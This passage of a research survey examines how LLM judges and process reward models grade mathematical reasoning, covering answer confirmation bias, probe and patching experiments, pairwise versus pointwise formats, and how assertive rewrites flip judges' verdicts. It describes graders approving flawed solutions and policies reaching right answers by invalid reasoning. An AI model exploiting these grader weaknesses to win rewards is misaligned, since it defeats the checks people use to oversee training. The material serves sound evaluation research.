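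Style could explain the contrast with the wrong-answer control, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the control solutions and graders might recognize its deliberate mistakes. Sun and colleagues therefore made 240 new control solutions that imitate the style of the original solutions. The five retested models still marked down between 88.75% and 99.58% of them.

The human participants were US adults with at least a high-school education, recruited online. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, without seeing any problem twice, and earned a small bonus for each correct response. They were 6.3 percentage points worse at grading VAIR solutions than at solving problems, whereas the gap for GPT 5 was more than 40 points. People also spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems.

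This doesn't quite show that people are better graders than most of the models. People graded only grade-school material, while the models' figures include the harder MATH problems. People were also harsher. They withheld full marks from 16.9% of the sound solutions, while no model did so for more than 9.5%. Harshness can raise the detection rate, since a grader that marked everything down would detect every flaw. Subtracting these false-alarm rates from the detection rates gives people 57.6 points, GPT 5 at most 48.2 and Claude Fable 5 at least 73.9.

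### Answer confirmation

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to an "answer confirmation bias", which works in three stages. The grader first solves the problem itself, as it was trained to do, and nearly always gets the right answer. It then finds that its answer matches the one in the solution. By the time it checks the steps, it has already settled on a conclusion, so it either misses the flaw or notices something odd but treats it as acceptable.

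The first evidence is the graders' own reasoning. GPT 5.4 recalculated every value in a shuffled solution, called the order "not ideal" and still gave full marks. On the problem about Henry's trip, DeepSeek R1 noted that the solution never mentions the 15 miles, but concluded that the student must have done the subtraction internally and gave a 3. Grading a circular solution to a problem about toy trucks, GPT 6 Astra credited the student with an equation the student never wrote.

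To count such cases, the team had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the graders' reasoning. On a sample of 100, its labels matched human labels about three-quarters of the time. The human annotators found that 38 graders had solved the problem first and 62 had gone through the solution step by step. The DeepSeek R1 and GPT 6 Astra examples are both step-by-step. So a grader can excuse a flaw without solving the problem first, and the three-stage explanation fits only some of the failures. The classifier's instructions also describe solving first as ending with the grader glossing over the student's steps, which builds part of the conclusion into the label.

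The second kind of evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations. This requires access to the model's weights, so Sun and colleagues used four open models. They trained a probe to separate sound solutions that the grader had accepted from flawed ones that it had rejected. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new cases of these two kinds, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the grader had accepted. As the grader wrote its evaluations of these wrongly accepted solutions, the probe's estimate of the chance that the reasoning was valid started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict.

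This result may only show that the probe learned to predict the grader's verdict, since every sound solution in its training data had a favorable verdict and every flawed one an unfavorable verdict. Such a probe would be wrong about every solution that fooled the grader, and its estimate would rise as the verdict approached. A second probe, whose training data included solutions that fooled the grader, partly answers this objection. It stayed near chance on those solutions in GPT-oss-20B, which suggests that the model's activations don't mark them as flawed.

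But the breakdown by type of flaw suggests the opposite. It compares how often the grader rejected flawed solutions with how often a probe trained on all three groups identified them.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: verdict | GPT-oss-20B: probe | Qwen3-235B: verdict | Qwen3-235B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
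| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

The grader rejected 22.8% of the shuffled solutions and the probe identified 84.0%, so the probe must have been right about most of those the grader missed. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the model registers the flaw internally but approves the solution anyway. Alternatively, the probe may detect only that the shuffled text is unusual, without the model connecting this to validity.

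The third experiment changes the grader's activations at the final answer but leaves the text as it was. The team took flawed solutions that the grader had marked correct, added 1 to the final answer and recorded the activations at that position. They then reran the original text with these activations patched in. Patching all layers changed the verdict from correct to incorrect in 52.2% to 85.6% of cases, depending on the model. Patching only the layer where the probe worked best changed it in 14.2% to 47.2%. The rates were similar for all four types of flaw.

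So the answer has a causal effect on the verdict. But the right answer may not have kept the judge from noticing the flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer deserves rejection anyway. In one published example, the patched grader rejects a circular solution because a coefficient should be 21 and not 22, and does not mention the missing derivation. The experiment is equally consistent with a judge that adds a bonus for a right answer and with one that stops reading the solution. Separating these explanations would require also patching wrong answers into sound solutions and checking whether those verdicts flip just as often.

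Process reward models can also miss flawed reasoning behind a right answer, even though developers train them to check each step. Sun and colleagues tested several and, for those that score each step, counted a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but 67.8% of those in VAIR, and only 49% of those with a missing step. It rejected more of the VAIR solutions than GPT 5 did, but it also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions. Two other process reward models and a holistic scoring model called Jev rejected fewer of the VAIR solutions, with the lowest rate at 41.6%.

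The team suggests two causes. Each sentence of a shuffled or incomplete solution may be true on its own, so a model that scores step by step can overlook that earlier steps are missing or out of order. Outcome-based training labels may also contribute, because the strong model that helps produce them can fill a gap without flagging it and still reach the right answer.

### The answer or the kind of flaw?

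VAIR solutions have right answers but contain gaps and scrambled steps, while the wrong-answer control solutions contain arithmetic mistakes, wrong formulas and misread questions. The two sets therefore differ in the kind of flaw as well as in the answer, and a grader might forgive a gap more easily than a wrong formula whatever the answer is. People were close to chance on missing steps, and many teachers would accept the short solution to Henry's trip. The rubric includes a warning against "logical leaps", but none of the six examples in the prompt loses marks for one. Some of the failures counted on VAIR may therefore reflect disagreement about how much a solution has to spell out.

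The detection threshold counts a grade of 2 for untidy presentation the same as a 0, but this matters little for most models because they rarely gave a 2. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave a 2 to 19.9% of the VAIR solutions. A bigger limitation is that VAIR contains no invalid calculations that happen to give the right answer, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64. All the items are also mathematics, so they provide little evidence of how models grade legal or medical reasoning.

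A second experiment changed the steps and the answer separately. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, examined a metric that counts a solution as a success only if the answer is right and an LLM judge approves the reasoning. They took 720 solutions with right answers and edited them mechanically. Any number they changed stayed close to the original, for example off by one or two. Three judges then voted three times on each version: DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and R1-distill, the small model the metric was designed around.

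| Version of the solution | V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle, answer right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer substituted throughout the trace | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The third row has sound steps and a wrong last line, like the slip in the 16/64 example. VAIR leaves this case out. The trace is the same as in the first row, so only the answer can explain the drop. Rejecting such a solution is defensible if the judge has to approve it as a whole. The results in the last row are harder to defend. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted solutions with the wrong value everywhere more often than those where only the last number was wrong, even though the former damages more of the reasoning. Both judges seem to check whether the trace and the answer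 agree. R1-distill doesn't show this pattern, but it accepted most wrong answers anyway.

The second row, where a wrong number in the middle made no measurable difference, may be less damning than it looks. The solvers wrote long traces, with limits of up to 65,536 tokens, and the altered number could sit in an aside or an abandoned attempt. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps relied on it, but they found the same result on each of five sets of problems, including short school exams. In another version, they deleted the last quarter of the trace and put the right answer back at the end. Acceptance fell by only 3 to 8 points, despite the visible gap.

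More thorough damage may be easier to spot. *C2-Faith* (2026) starts from 450 traces in which human annotators had approved every step. It either replaces one middle step with a step that doesn't follow or deletes between 10% and 70% of the middle steps. According to Taşaltı and colleagues, *C2-Faith* found that judges notice that a trace is wrong far more reliably than they locate the error.

All these flaws are artificial, but strong models also produce flawed solutions with right answers on their own. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which a small model had reached the right answer only through invalid reasoning. They then checked the reasoning behind the right answers that leading models of 2025 gave to the same problems. It was invalid in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. They chose the problems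 to provoke this, so the rates are far higher than in ordinary use. We can't tell from VAIR whether graders catch these natural flaws more often than the planted ones.

### When the trace sways the verdict on the answer

The influence also runs in the other direction. For *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, researchers asked ten judges whether an answer was correct, once with the answer alone and once with the trace as well. On a set of factual questions, the model that wrote the answers, Qwen3-8B, was right only 23.2% of the time. The published error rates are shares of all answers. Dividing them by the number of wrong or right answers gives a clearer picture:

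| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer alone | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Right answers rejected, answer alone | Right answers rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the trace made the weak judge approve more answers and the strong judges approve fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected many more of the wrong answers, but it also rejected almost half of the right ones. On GSM8K, the weak judges' extra approvals raised their measured accuracy because 94% of the answers were right. Even the strong judges approved more answers when the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1, whose traces are more polished.

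The researchers then added four true but irrelevant sentences to each trace, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With these at the start, Qwen3-8B's approval rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers and the arguments for them hadn't changed. The same sentences had much less effect at the end of the trace. Making all four sentences false lowered Qwen3-8B's rate further, to 47.6%, but GPT-4o's was 23.4%, slightly higher than with true ones. The interruption itself therefore affected GPT-4o more than whether the added sentences were true. The judges had to answer without writing any reasoning, and a judge that reasons first might be less affected.

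Some of this may be general leniency. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models reason about single answers and then judge them. Every model approved more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on a broad multiple-choice exam. General leniency can't explain the VAIR results, though, because the graders there marked down nearly every flawed solution with a wrong answer. *Do Before You Judge* recommends that the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as a guide. This ties its accuracy as a judge more closely to its ability to solve the problem. It looks risky for grading steps, because it makes the first two stages of answer confirmation part of the procedure.

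An older study, *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), suggests that judges also respond to how a capable model writes. The judges saw two solutions to a mathematics problem and had to say which were correct, so this wasn't pointwise grading. When only one solution was correct, they usually identified it if it came from the stronger model, but their accuracy was often below 20% if it came from the weaker one. Simple classifiers that saw only word choice or grammatical patterns could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts. However, style and correctness tend to go together, so a predictable verdict doesn't prove that the judge ignored the reasoning.

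### Several grades from one impression

Giving separate scores in a rubric may not protect the grading of the steps from the influence of the answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade reasoning traces by Claude Opus 4.5 from 0 to 100 on logical coherence, completeness, clarity and how well the reasoning justified the answer. All the scores correlated at 0.9 or more, and the team kept only the overall grade. At that level of correlation, a single common factor accounts for at least 92.5% of the variation in the four scores. A trace with clear prose and a missing step should score high on clarity and low on completeness, so either such traces were rare or the judge didn't grade them that way.

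We can't tell which from the correlation alone. Good traces may really be good in every respect, especially when one strong model wrote them all. But a developer who averages four such scores can't assume they are four independent checks. Splitting the work into separate calls may help. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one judge for the final answer and four others, each checking for one kind of faulty step. Their verdicts agreed well with human labels, with an F1 score of 0.93 (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms).

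### Hiding the final answer

If the answer distorts the grade, the obvious remedy is to remove it before the judge reads the trace. This should work for the slip, which differs from the sound solution only in its last line. With that line removed from both, any consistent judge must give them the same grade. In the experiment by Taşaltı and colleagues, changing only the last number lowered acceptance by 20 to 75 points, and hiding that number would remove the difference.

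The answer is harder to hide in the lucky solution. Its last step says that cancelling the sixes "leaves 1 over 4", so deleting the final line doesn't remove the answer. A circular solution may repeat the answer in every paragraph. Deleting every mention would remove parts of the argument, and a strict grader should then mark the solution down for the gap. Hiding the answer makes the comparison harder but doesn't prevent it, because the judge can solve the problem itself and see that the trace is heading toward the right result.

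Romanou and colleagues stripped the final answers from the traces to avoid bias, but they put the correct answer in the judge's prompt, so the judge could compare it with the conclusion each trace reached. One of the four grading criteria was how well the reasoning justified the chosen answer, which the judge could no longer see. Traces that led to right answers still got higher grades. This could be outcome bias, or better reasoning may simply lead to right answers more often.

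Nobody seems to have published the direct test, grading the same flawed traces with and without their answers. The test would also need sound traces with their answers removed, to show how much the removal alone lowers the score. The patching experiment comes close, but it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and a judge may react differently to a wrong answer than to a missing one.

Another option is to leave the answer in and tell the judge how to treat it. *CALM* (2026), a paper on shortening reasoning traces, instructs its judge to treat the stated answer as "a claim to assess, not a reference answer" and not to use it as evidence for missing steps. The paper uses this prompt to compare methods and doesn't test it against other wordings. Sun and colleagues gave their open models a short prompt that was at least as explicit, telling them to reject any solution with a logical gap even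 if the final answer was right. Qwen3-4B still rejected only 13.7% of the solutions with a missing step.

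## Controlled tests of pairwise judging with a reference trace

A developer can give the judge a reference to compare the trace with instead of hiding the answer. In a small 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 trials when grading mathematics. Giving it a reference it had written beforehand cut the failures to 3, while telling it to solve the problem first cut them to 6.

Both of the modified prompts rely on GPT-4 solving the problem itself. When it did so with the two answers in view, it often repeated their mistakes. It can't copy those mistakes if it writes its solution before seeing the answers, and since GPT-4 wrote the solution, the benefit didn't come from outside knowledge. The difference between 6 failures and 3 could easily be chance in a test this small, but the drop from 14 to 3 is unlikely to be. Every failure involves a wrong answer, so the test doesn't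 measure how GPT-4 judges flawed steps that lead to a right one.

### Swapping answers between traces

Sutawika and colleagues recombined steps and answers to test the effect of each separately. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reason in languages other than English. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared two of the model's responses at a time, and one version of its prompt also contained an English solution as a guide.

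The team sampled responses from a partly trained version of the model, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and attached answers from one group to reasoning from the other. With 16/64, for example, the failed solution's steps (subtract 10 from top and bottom, then divide by 6) might end with the answer 1/4, and the sound solution's steps with 1/9. Each pair contained one trace with reasoning from the right-answer group and one with reasoning from the wrong-answer group. Accuracy is how often the judge picked the former. The judge had to choose one, so guessing would score 50%.

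| Answers in the pair | Accuracy without reference | Accuracy with reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong (unaltered traces) | 76.42% | 85.77% | +9.35 |
| Both wrong | 46.53% | 59.90% | +13.37 |
| Both right | 81.08% | 77.16% | −3.92 |

The reference made the judge slightly worse on pairs with two right answers, the case that matters most for telling a sound solution from a lucky one. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that the reference shows the judge what good reasoning looks like, and so helps most when the answers don't settle which trace is better. The results for pairs with two wrong answers do fit that explanation.

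The results don't fit the additive model either. In that model, the bonus for a right answer cancels when both answers are right or both are wrong, so the judge should do equally well on the last two rows. Without a reference, the judge was right 81% of the time on one of these rows and slightly worse than guessing on the other.

The judge may be penalizing traces whose steps and answer disagree, as two of the judges tested by Taşaltı and colleagues seemed to do. When both answers are right, the mismatch is in the trace with the bad reasoning, so noticing it helps. When both are wrong, the mismatch is in the trace with the good reasoning, so noticing it hurts. Let $d$ be the pull of better steps on the judge's preference, $b$ the pull of a right answer and $m$ the penalty for a mismatch. The margins in favor of the better reasoning are then

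$$\text{ordinary: } d + b \qquad \text{both right: } d + m \qquad \text{both wrong: } d - m$$

The Bradley–Terry formula, run backward, turns each accuracy into a margin, and solving for the three unknowns gives:

| | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Better steps ($d$) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Right answer ($b$) | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Mismatch ($m$) | 0.80 | 0.41 |

On this reading, the reference makes the judge slightly more sensitive to the steps but nearly doubles the effect of a right answer. The larger effect of the answer accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement on ordinary pairs. Three unknowns can always be fitted exactly to three numbers, so the fit illustrates this reading but doesn't test it. It also assumes that the bad reasoning kept its original wrong answer in the both-wrong pairs, which the paper doesn't state explicitly.

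The labels are a more serious limitation, because Sutawika and colleagues counted reasoning as correct if it had originally led to a right answer. By that standard, cancelling the sixes is correct reasoning and the steps in the slip are incorrect. A judge would lose a point for preferring the slip's steps to the lucky solution's. The both-right row therefore shows how well a judge spots reasoning that originally led to a different answer, but not how well it spots invalid reasoning that led to the right one.

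The two prompts also give the judge different instructions. With the reference, the judge has to pick the response with the "closest meaning and intent" to the solution. Without it, the judge picks whichever response is "preferable". As printed, the second prompt still tells the judge to expect a correct solution, but doesn't include one. Matching a solution is a different task from assessing an argument. If two responses end in the same right answer, both look close to the reference, and that alone might explain the small drop. The first instruction would also put a response with valid but unusual reasoning at a disadvantage.

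The paper doesn't report the number of pairs for any row. With independent samples, distinguishing a 4-point drop from chance would take roughly 800 pairs per judge, whereas the 13-point gain when both answers are wrong would take only about 100, so that gain is the more secure result. Some of it may be specific to the languages involved. Sutawika and colleagues chose an English guide because a judge may read Swahili or Telugu poorly, and a guide makes the task more like checking a translation. A judge reading English mathematics needs that help less.

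They also found that the reference made the judge's preferences less intransitive. They plot the rates using the PNT measure from Xu and colleagues but don't state the values. The judge with the reference had the lower rate at every group size, and both judges' rates rose with group size. This rise makes sense if the rate is the share of groups with at least one inconsistent triplet, because eight responses contain 56 triplets and three contain only one.

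A shared reference should make pairwise judgments more consistent, since measuring each response's closeness to the same text is close to giving it a single score. But consistency is a weak guide to accuracy, because a judge that always preferred the longer response would also never produce a cycle.

### An opponent written from the answer

In HIPPO, Lin and colleagues deliberately compare each candidate with a weak reference, a hinted trace in which the model argues for an answer already in its prompt. Such reasoning tends to be weaker than reasoning written before the answer, so a candidate that isn't judged better is suspect.

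To check whether small models can make this comparison, Lin and colleagues took traces with right answers and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label each one good or bad. A good trace had to pass every item of a rubric on facts, calculation, logic and unsupported assertions. Three small models then judged the traces in both formats. In the pointwise format, they assessed one trace at a time, and Lin and colleagues report how often they agreed with Gemini's label. In the pairwise format, they compared traces with hinted ones, and Lin and colleagues report the AUROC.

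AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen good trace scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two good traces have win rates of 0.9 and 0.6, and two bad ones have 0.7 and 0.2. The good trace scores higher in three of the four good–bad pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. A judge that guesses at random gets 50% on average.

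Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on a pass mark, so the two can differ widely for the same judge. If a lenient judge gives every good trace a 9 and every bad trace an 8, and the pass mark is 7, it approves everything. When half the traces are good, its accuracy is 50% but its AUROC is 100%. A low pointwise accuracy may therefore reflect leniency, which GRPO removes anyway, rather than an inability to rank traces.

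A textbook assumption allows a rough conversion. If half the traces are good, and the scores of good and bad traces follow bell curves of equal width whose centers are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column applies this to the published AUROC figures.

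| Judge | Pointwise accuracy | Pairwise AUROC | Accuracy implied by the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 68.0% | about 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.9% | 73.2% | about 67% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 78.4% | about 71% |

In the published columns, the two weaker judges appear to gain a lot from the pairwise format, and the strongest, Qwen3 4B, appears to gain nothing. After conversion, the weaker judges still gain 10 points or more, but Qwen3 4B does worse in the pairwise format than in the pointwise one. The conversion depends on its assumptions, and the paper doesn't give the share of good traces. If three-quarters of them were good, a judge could reach 75% accuracy by approving everything, and 78.2% would no longer look impressive.

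It makes sense that the strongest judge, Qwen3 4B, has little to gain from pairwise judging, since its single grades already separate good traces from bad ones. When a weak judge gives nearly every trace the same verdict, a comparison can recover an ordering that the single grades lost. Neither format will help with a flaw that the judge doesn't notice. Pairwise judging also used more judge calls. If the test followed HIPPO's training setup, each pairwise score averages 16 verdicts, while each pointwise score is a single grade.

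A third measure, Precision@1, is how often the top-ranked trace is a good one. Qwen2.5 7B scored highest at 86.9%, ahead of Qwen3 4B at 84.7% and Llama 3.1 8B at 72.7%. These figures also depend on the share of traces that are good, which is not given, since picking at random would score that share on average.

All of the labels come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the scores measure agreement with that model rather than correctness. In the VAIR test by Sun and colleagues, the same model gave full marks to about a fifth of the flawed solutions with right answers. A small judge that caught one of those flaws would be marked wrong here. The pairwise prompt also lists some of the same faults as the labeling rubric, such as unexplained numbers and reasoning reverse-engineered from the answer. The paper includes no prompt for the pointwise judges, so they may have worked without that list. It is also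 unclear from the paper whether the judges had to sort the hinted traces. If they did, they could have earned part of their score just by recognizing the hinted style.

### How good should the opponent be?

Lin and colleagues report that the scores of good and bad traces differ more when traces are compared with hinted opponents than when ordinary traces are compared with each other. They attribute this to flaws occurring together, so that a judge needs to find only one of them. Their figures support this explanation only weakly. Average agreement across six pairs of rubric items was 0.74 for hinted traces and 0.69 for traces from standard reinforcement learning.

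The strength of the opponent may matter more. Suppose a good trace beats a bad one 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives these win rates against different opponents:

| Opponent | Good trace wins | Bad trace wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far better than both | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Equal to the good trace | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Halfway between the two | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
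| Equal to the bad trace | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Far worse than both | 99% | 90% | 9 points |

A reference trace used as an opponent separates two traces best when its quality lies between theirs. Hinted traces may fall in that range because the policy writes them itself, helped by knowing the answer but hindered by how it has to argue. A flawless solution by a much stronger model would be a poor opponent for a weak policy because nearly every candidate would lose to it, though it could still work well as a guide.

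### Comparing only traces with right answers

Like HIPPO, two other studies compare only traces with right answers, but they don't use a reference trace. They show how much the reasoning can differ even when the answers agree.

In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained small student models to solve problems with help from a larger teacher. They compared three main approaches. Plain GRPO rewards only the right answer. The second approach adds a soft penalty for straying from what the teacher would write, averaged over the trace. Their own method sets a hard limit on how far the student can stray at every point in the trace. A judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then compared different students' solutions to problems that both had answered correctly. A solution won only if the judge preferred it in both orders.

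One of their examples is a solution that reached the right answer by luck, without anyone having planted the error. A 300-foot whale has four 45-inch remoras attached, and the task is to give the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the whale's. The remoras total 15 feet, so the answer is 5%. The student trained with plain GRPO added the remoras' length to the whale's, divided 15 by 315 to get 4.76%, and rounded to the nearest whole number. The judge compared this with a sound solution that had the same answer and identified the wrong addition.

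On MATH, the Qwen student got almost the same share of answers right with plain GRPO (34.84%) as with the hard limit (34.86%), so checking answers alone would show almost no difference between the two methods. Their win rates, however, were 25.5% and 56.2%, respectively.

The same judge also audited solutions one at a time for errors, which allows a rough comparison of the two formats. Zimmer and colleagues report the share of all problems where the answer was right and the judge found no error. Dividing that by the share where the answer was right gives the pass rate among right answers. The table uses their main hard-limit setting and the soft-penalty setting they single out when discussing win rates. A dash marks a win rate that they plot but don't state.

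| Student and problems | Training | Right answers that pass the single audit | Pairwise win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | Plain GRPO | 79.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen, MATH | Soft penalty | 89.5% | 67.7% |
| Qwen, MATH | Hard limit | 86.1% | 56.2% |
| Llama, MATH | Plain GRPO | 68.7% | – |
| Llama, MATH | Soft penalty | 69.6% | 40.5% |
| Llama, MATH | Hard limit | 68.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen, grade-school problems | Plain GRPO | 84.4% | 30.9% |
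| Qwen, grade-school problems | Soft penalty | 86.4% | – |
| Qwen, grade-school problems | Hard limit | 86.4% | 60.6% |

For the Qwen student on MATH, the audit and the pairwise comparison ranked the three methods in the same order. For the Llama student, the soft penalty and the hard limit did almost equally well in the audit, but the hard limit did clearly better in the comparison. The comparison may have captured differences in rigor that a pass-or-fail audit misses, but it may also have rewarded presentation. The audit prompt instructs the judge to ignore style, while the pairwise prompt instructs it to consider clarity, structure and explanation as well as rigor. On the grade-school problems, pass rates differed by two points and win rates by 30, which suggests that wins depended on much more than outright errors.

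The pairwise prompt is also unusual in telling the judge that both responses reach the correct answer and that it needn't solve the problem. In principle, this removes the first stage of the answer confirmation that Sun and colleagues describe. Zimmer and colleagues didn't run the comparison without that sentence in the prompt, so its effect is unknown. Their human check of the judge covered only the single audits.

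Matching also shifts the comparison toward easier problems, because a pair exists only if both students got the answer right. ProcessBench found faulty steps behind right answers far more often on hard problems, so a matched comparison may leave out many of the cases it is meant to find.

Matched traces can be compared without a pairwise judge. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, had two small Qwen models answer recent competition and science problems up to eight times each. They kept the correct responses and used three rules to choose among them. Self-Certainty picks the response in which the model was most confident in its predictions. UID-Conj picks one where uncertainty varies over the whole trace but changes smoothly from one part to the next. The control picks at random. A judge that saw neither the rule nor a reference then rated the chosen traces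 for validity, sufficiency, consistency and relevance. It apparently scored each trace on its own, and the trace with the higher total won.

| Comparison | Qwen3-1.7B: wins minus losses | Qwen3-4B: wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Certainty against random | +13.2 points | +11.7 points |
| UID-Conj against random | −7.7 points | −0.5 points |
| UID-Conj against Self-Certainty | −22.0 points | −15.4 points |

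So separate grades can also reveal differences among traces with right answers, at least on average, as the additive model predicts. More than half of the comparisons with random selection were ties, some because both rules had picked the same response. Direct comparison might have broken some of the other ties, but Gwak and Ritter didn't try it.

They also found that the kind of traces the judge rated lower were often better for training. Models trained with UID-Conj beat those trained with Self-Certainty in several settings. The ratings and the training used different sets of traces, so this doesn't prove that weaker reasoning makes better training data. But a judge's preference among correct traces does need a separate check before a developer uses it as a reward.

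### What a combined test would need

Each of these studies varies some of the relevant conditions and leaves others fixed or tangled together.

| Study | Format | Reference | Answers in the compared traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Pairwise | None or guide | As the two models wrote them |
| Sutawika and colleagues | Pairwise | None or guide | Mixed, both wrong or both right |
| Lin and colleagues | Pointwise and pairwise | Hinted opponent, pairwise only | All right |
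| Zimmer and colleagues | Pointwise and pairwise | None | Both right in the pairwise test |
| Gwak and Ritter | Apparently pointwise | None | All right |

None of the five studies varies format, reference and answer correctness together. They also don't use a solution known to be sound as the opponent, although the formal argument for canceling outcome bias applies most directly to that setup. The judges in the newer studies are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, and HIPPO's results give some reason to expect smaller gains with stronger judges.

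VAIR could support a fuller test, because its flawed solutions reach the right answers and each problem also has a sound worked solution. A judge would grade each flawed solution alone and compare it with the sound one, both with and without a separate guide. Replacing the answers in both traces with the same wrong answer would add the missing wrong-answer conditions. The instructions and the number of judge calls would have to stay the same throughout, and the labels would have to come from the known flaws, not from the final answers.

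Solutions with a missing step would be the most informative. If a judge gives such a solution full marks on its own but reliably prefers the complete version when it sees both, it can detect the gap, and comparison with a reference reveals this. But the complete version is also longer, so the test would need a third version, padded to the same length with the step still missing. A judge that favors the padded version as much as the complete one is responding to length.

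## Controlled tests in which pairwise judging is less reliable

Visible differences other than length can also sway a comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, and counted how often four judges changed their verdicts. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with about 9% for preferences based on absolute scores. If the same is true of reasoning traces, a comparison that removes outcome bias may introduce a bias toward confident writing.

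### Rewriting the weaker response

The flip rates come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, with answers from six early chatbots. The judge first compared two responses, in both orders and with a tie allowed, or scored each one from 1 to 7. OpenAI's o3-mini, instructed to change the tone but keep every fact, figure and mistake, then rewrote the losing response. A flip means the judge now preferred the rewritten response. In one item, a chatbot calculates that 15 people boarded a bus, when the correct number is 38. The assertive version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

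| Judge | Flips, scores | Flips, pairwise | Ties on equal pairs, scores | Ties on equal pairs, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The larger judges did no better than the small ones. The last two columns come from a second dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, in which each of 400 prompts has formatting rules that a program can check. Both responses in a pair were supposed to follow all the rules and differ only in tone. Judges were instructed to consider only the rules, so the right verdict was a tie. Pointwise scores usually tied, but the pairwise judges nearly always picked a winner.

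The pairs weren't always equal, though. One published prompt forbids the word "no", but the assertive rewrite uses it twice, so a judge should have preferred the original instead of declaring a tie.

The tests that produced the flip rates didn't check whether the original preference was correct. They also had no control in which o3-mini reworded the response without changing its tone, so some of the 35% may come from close calls that any rewording would have tipped. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI judges gave pairs of responses average grades that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When the judges had to choose between such responses repeatedly, their choices often changed.

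A further experiment avoids both problems by using responses that are known to be worse because they break one, two or three formatting rules. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B could usually tell these from fully compliant responses with either pairwise or pointwise judging. After GPT-4 made the worse responses more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply for those that broke one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy hardly changed.

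Tripathi and colleagues also ranked the six chatbots, then made the responses of the bottom three more assertive. These three climbed much further in the pairwise ranking than in the score-based one. But stable scores aren't necessarily accurate. When scoring, the judge had placed GPT-4 in the bottom three, below Alpaca-13B, a small early open model.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured what a judge loses by scoring coarsely. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chat responses, once by scoring each response from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% in the direct comparisons. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, one response had a better reference label, and direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the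 labels were close to 94.1% when they were far apart.

### Responses built to fool the judge

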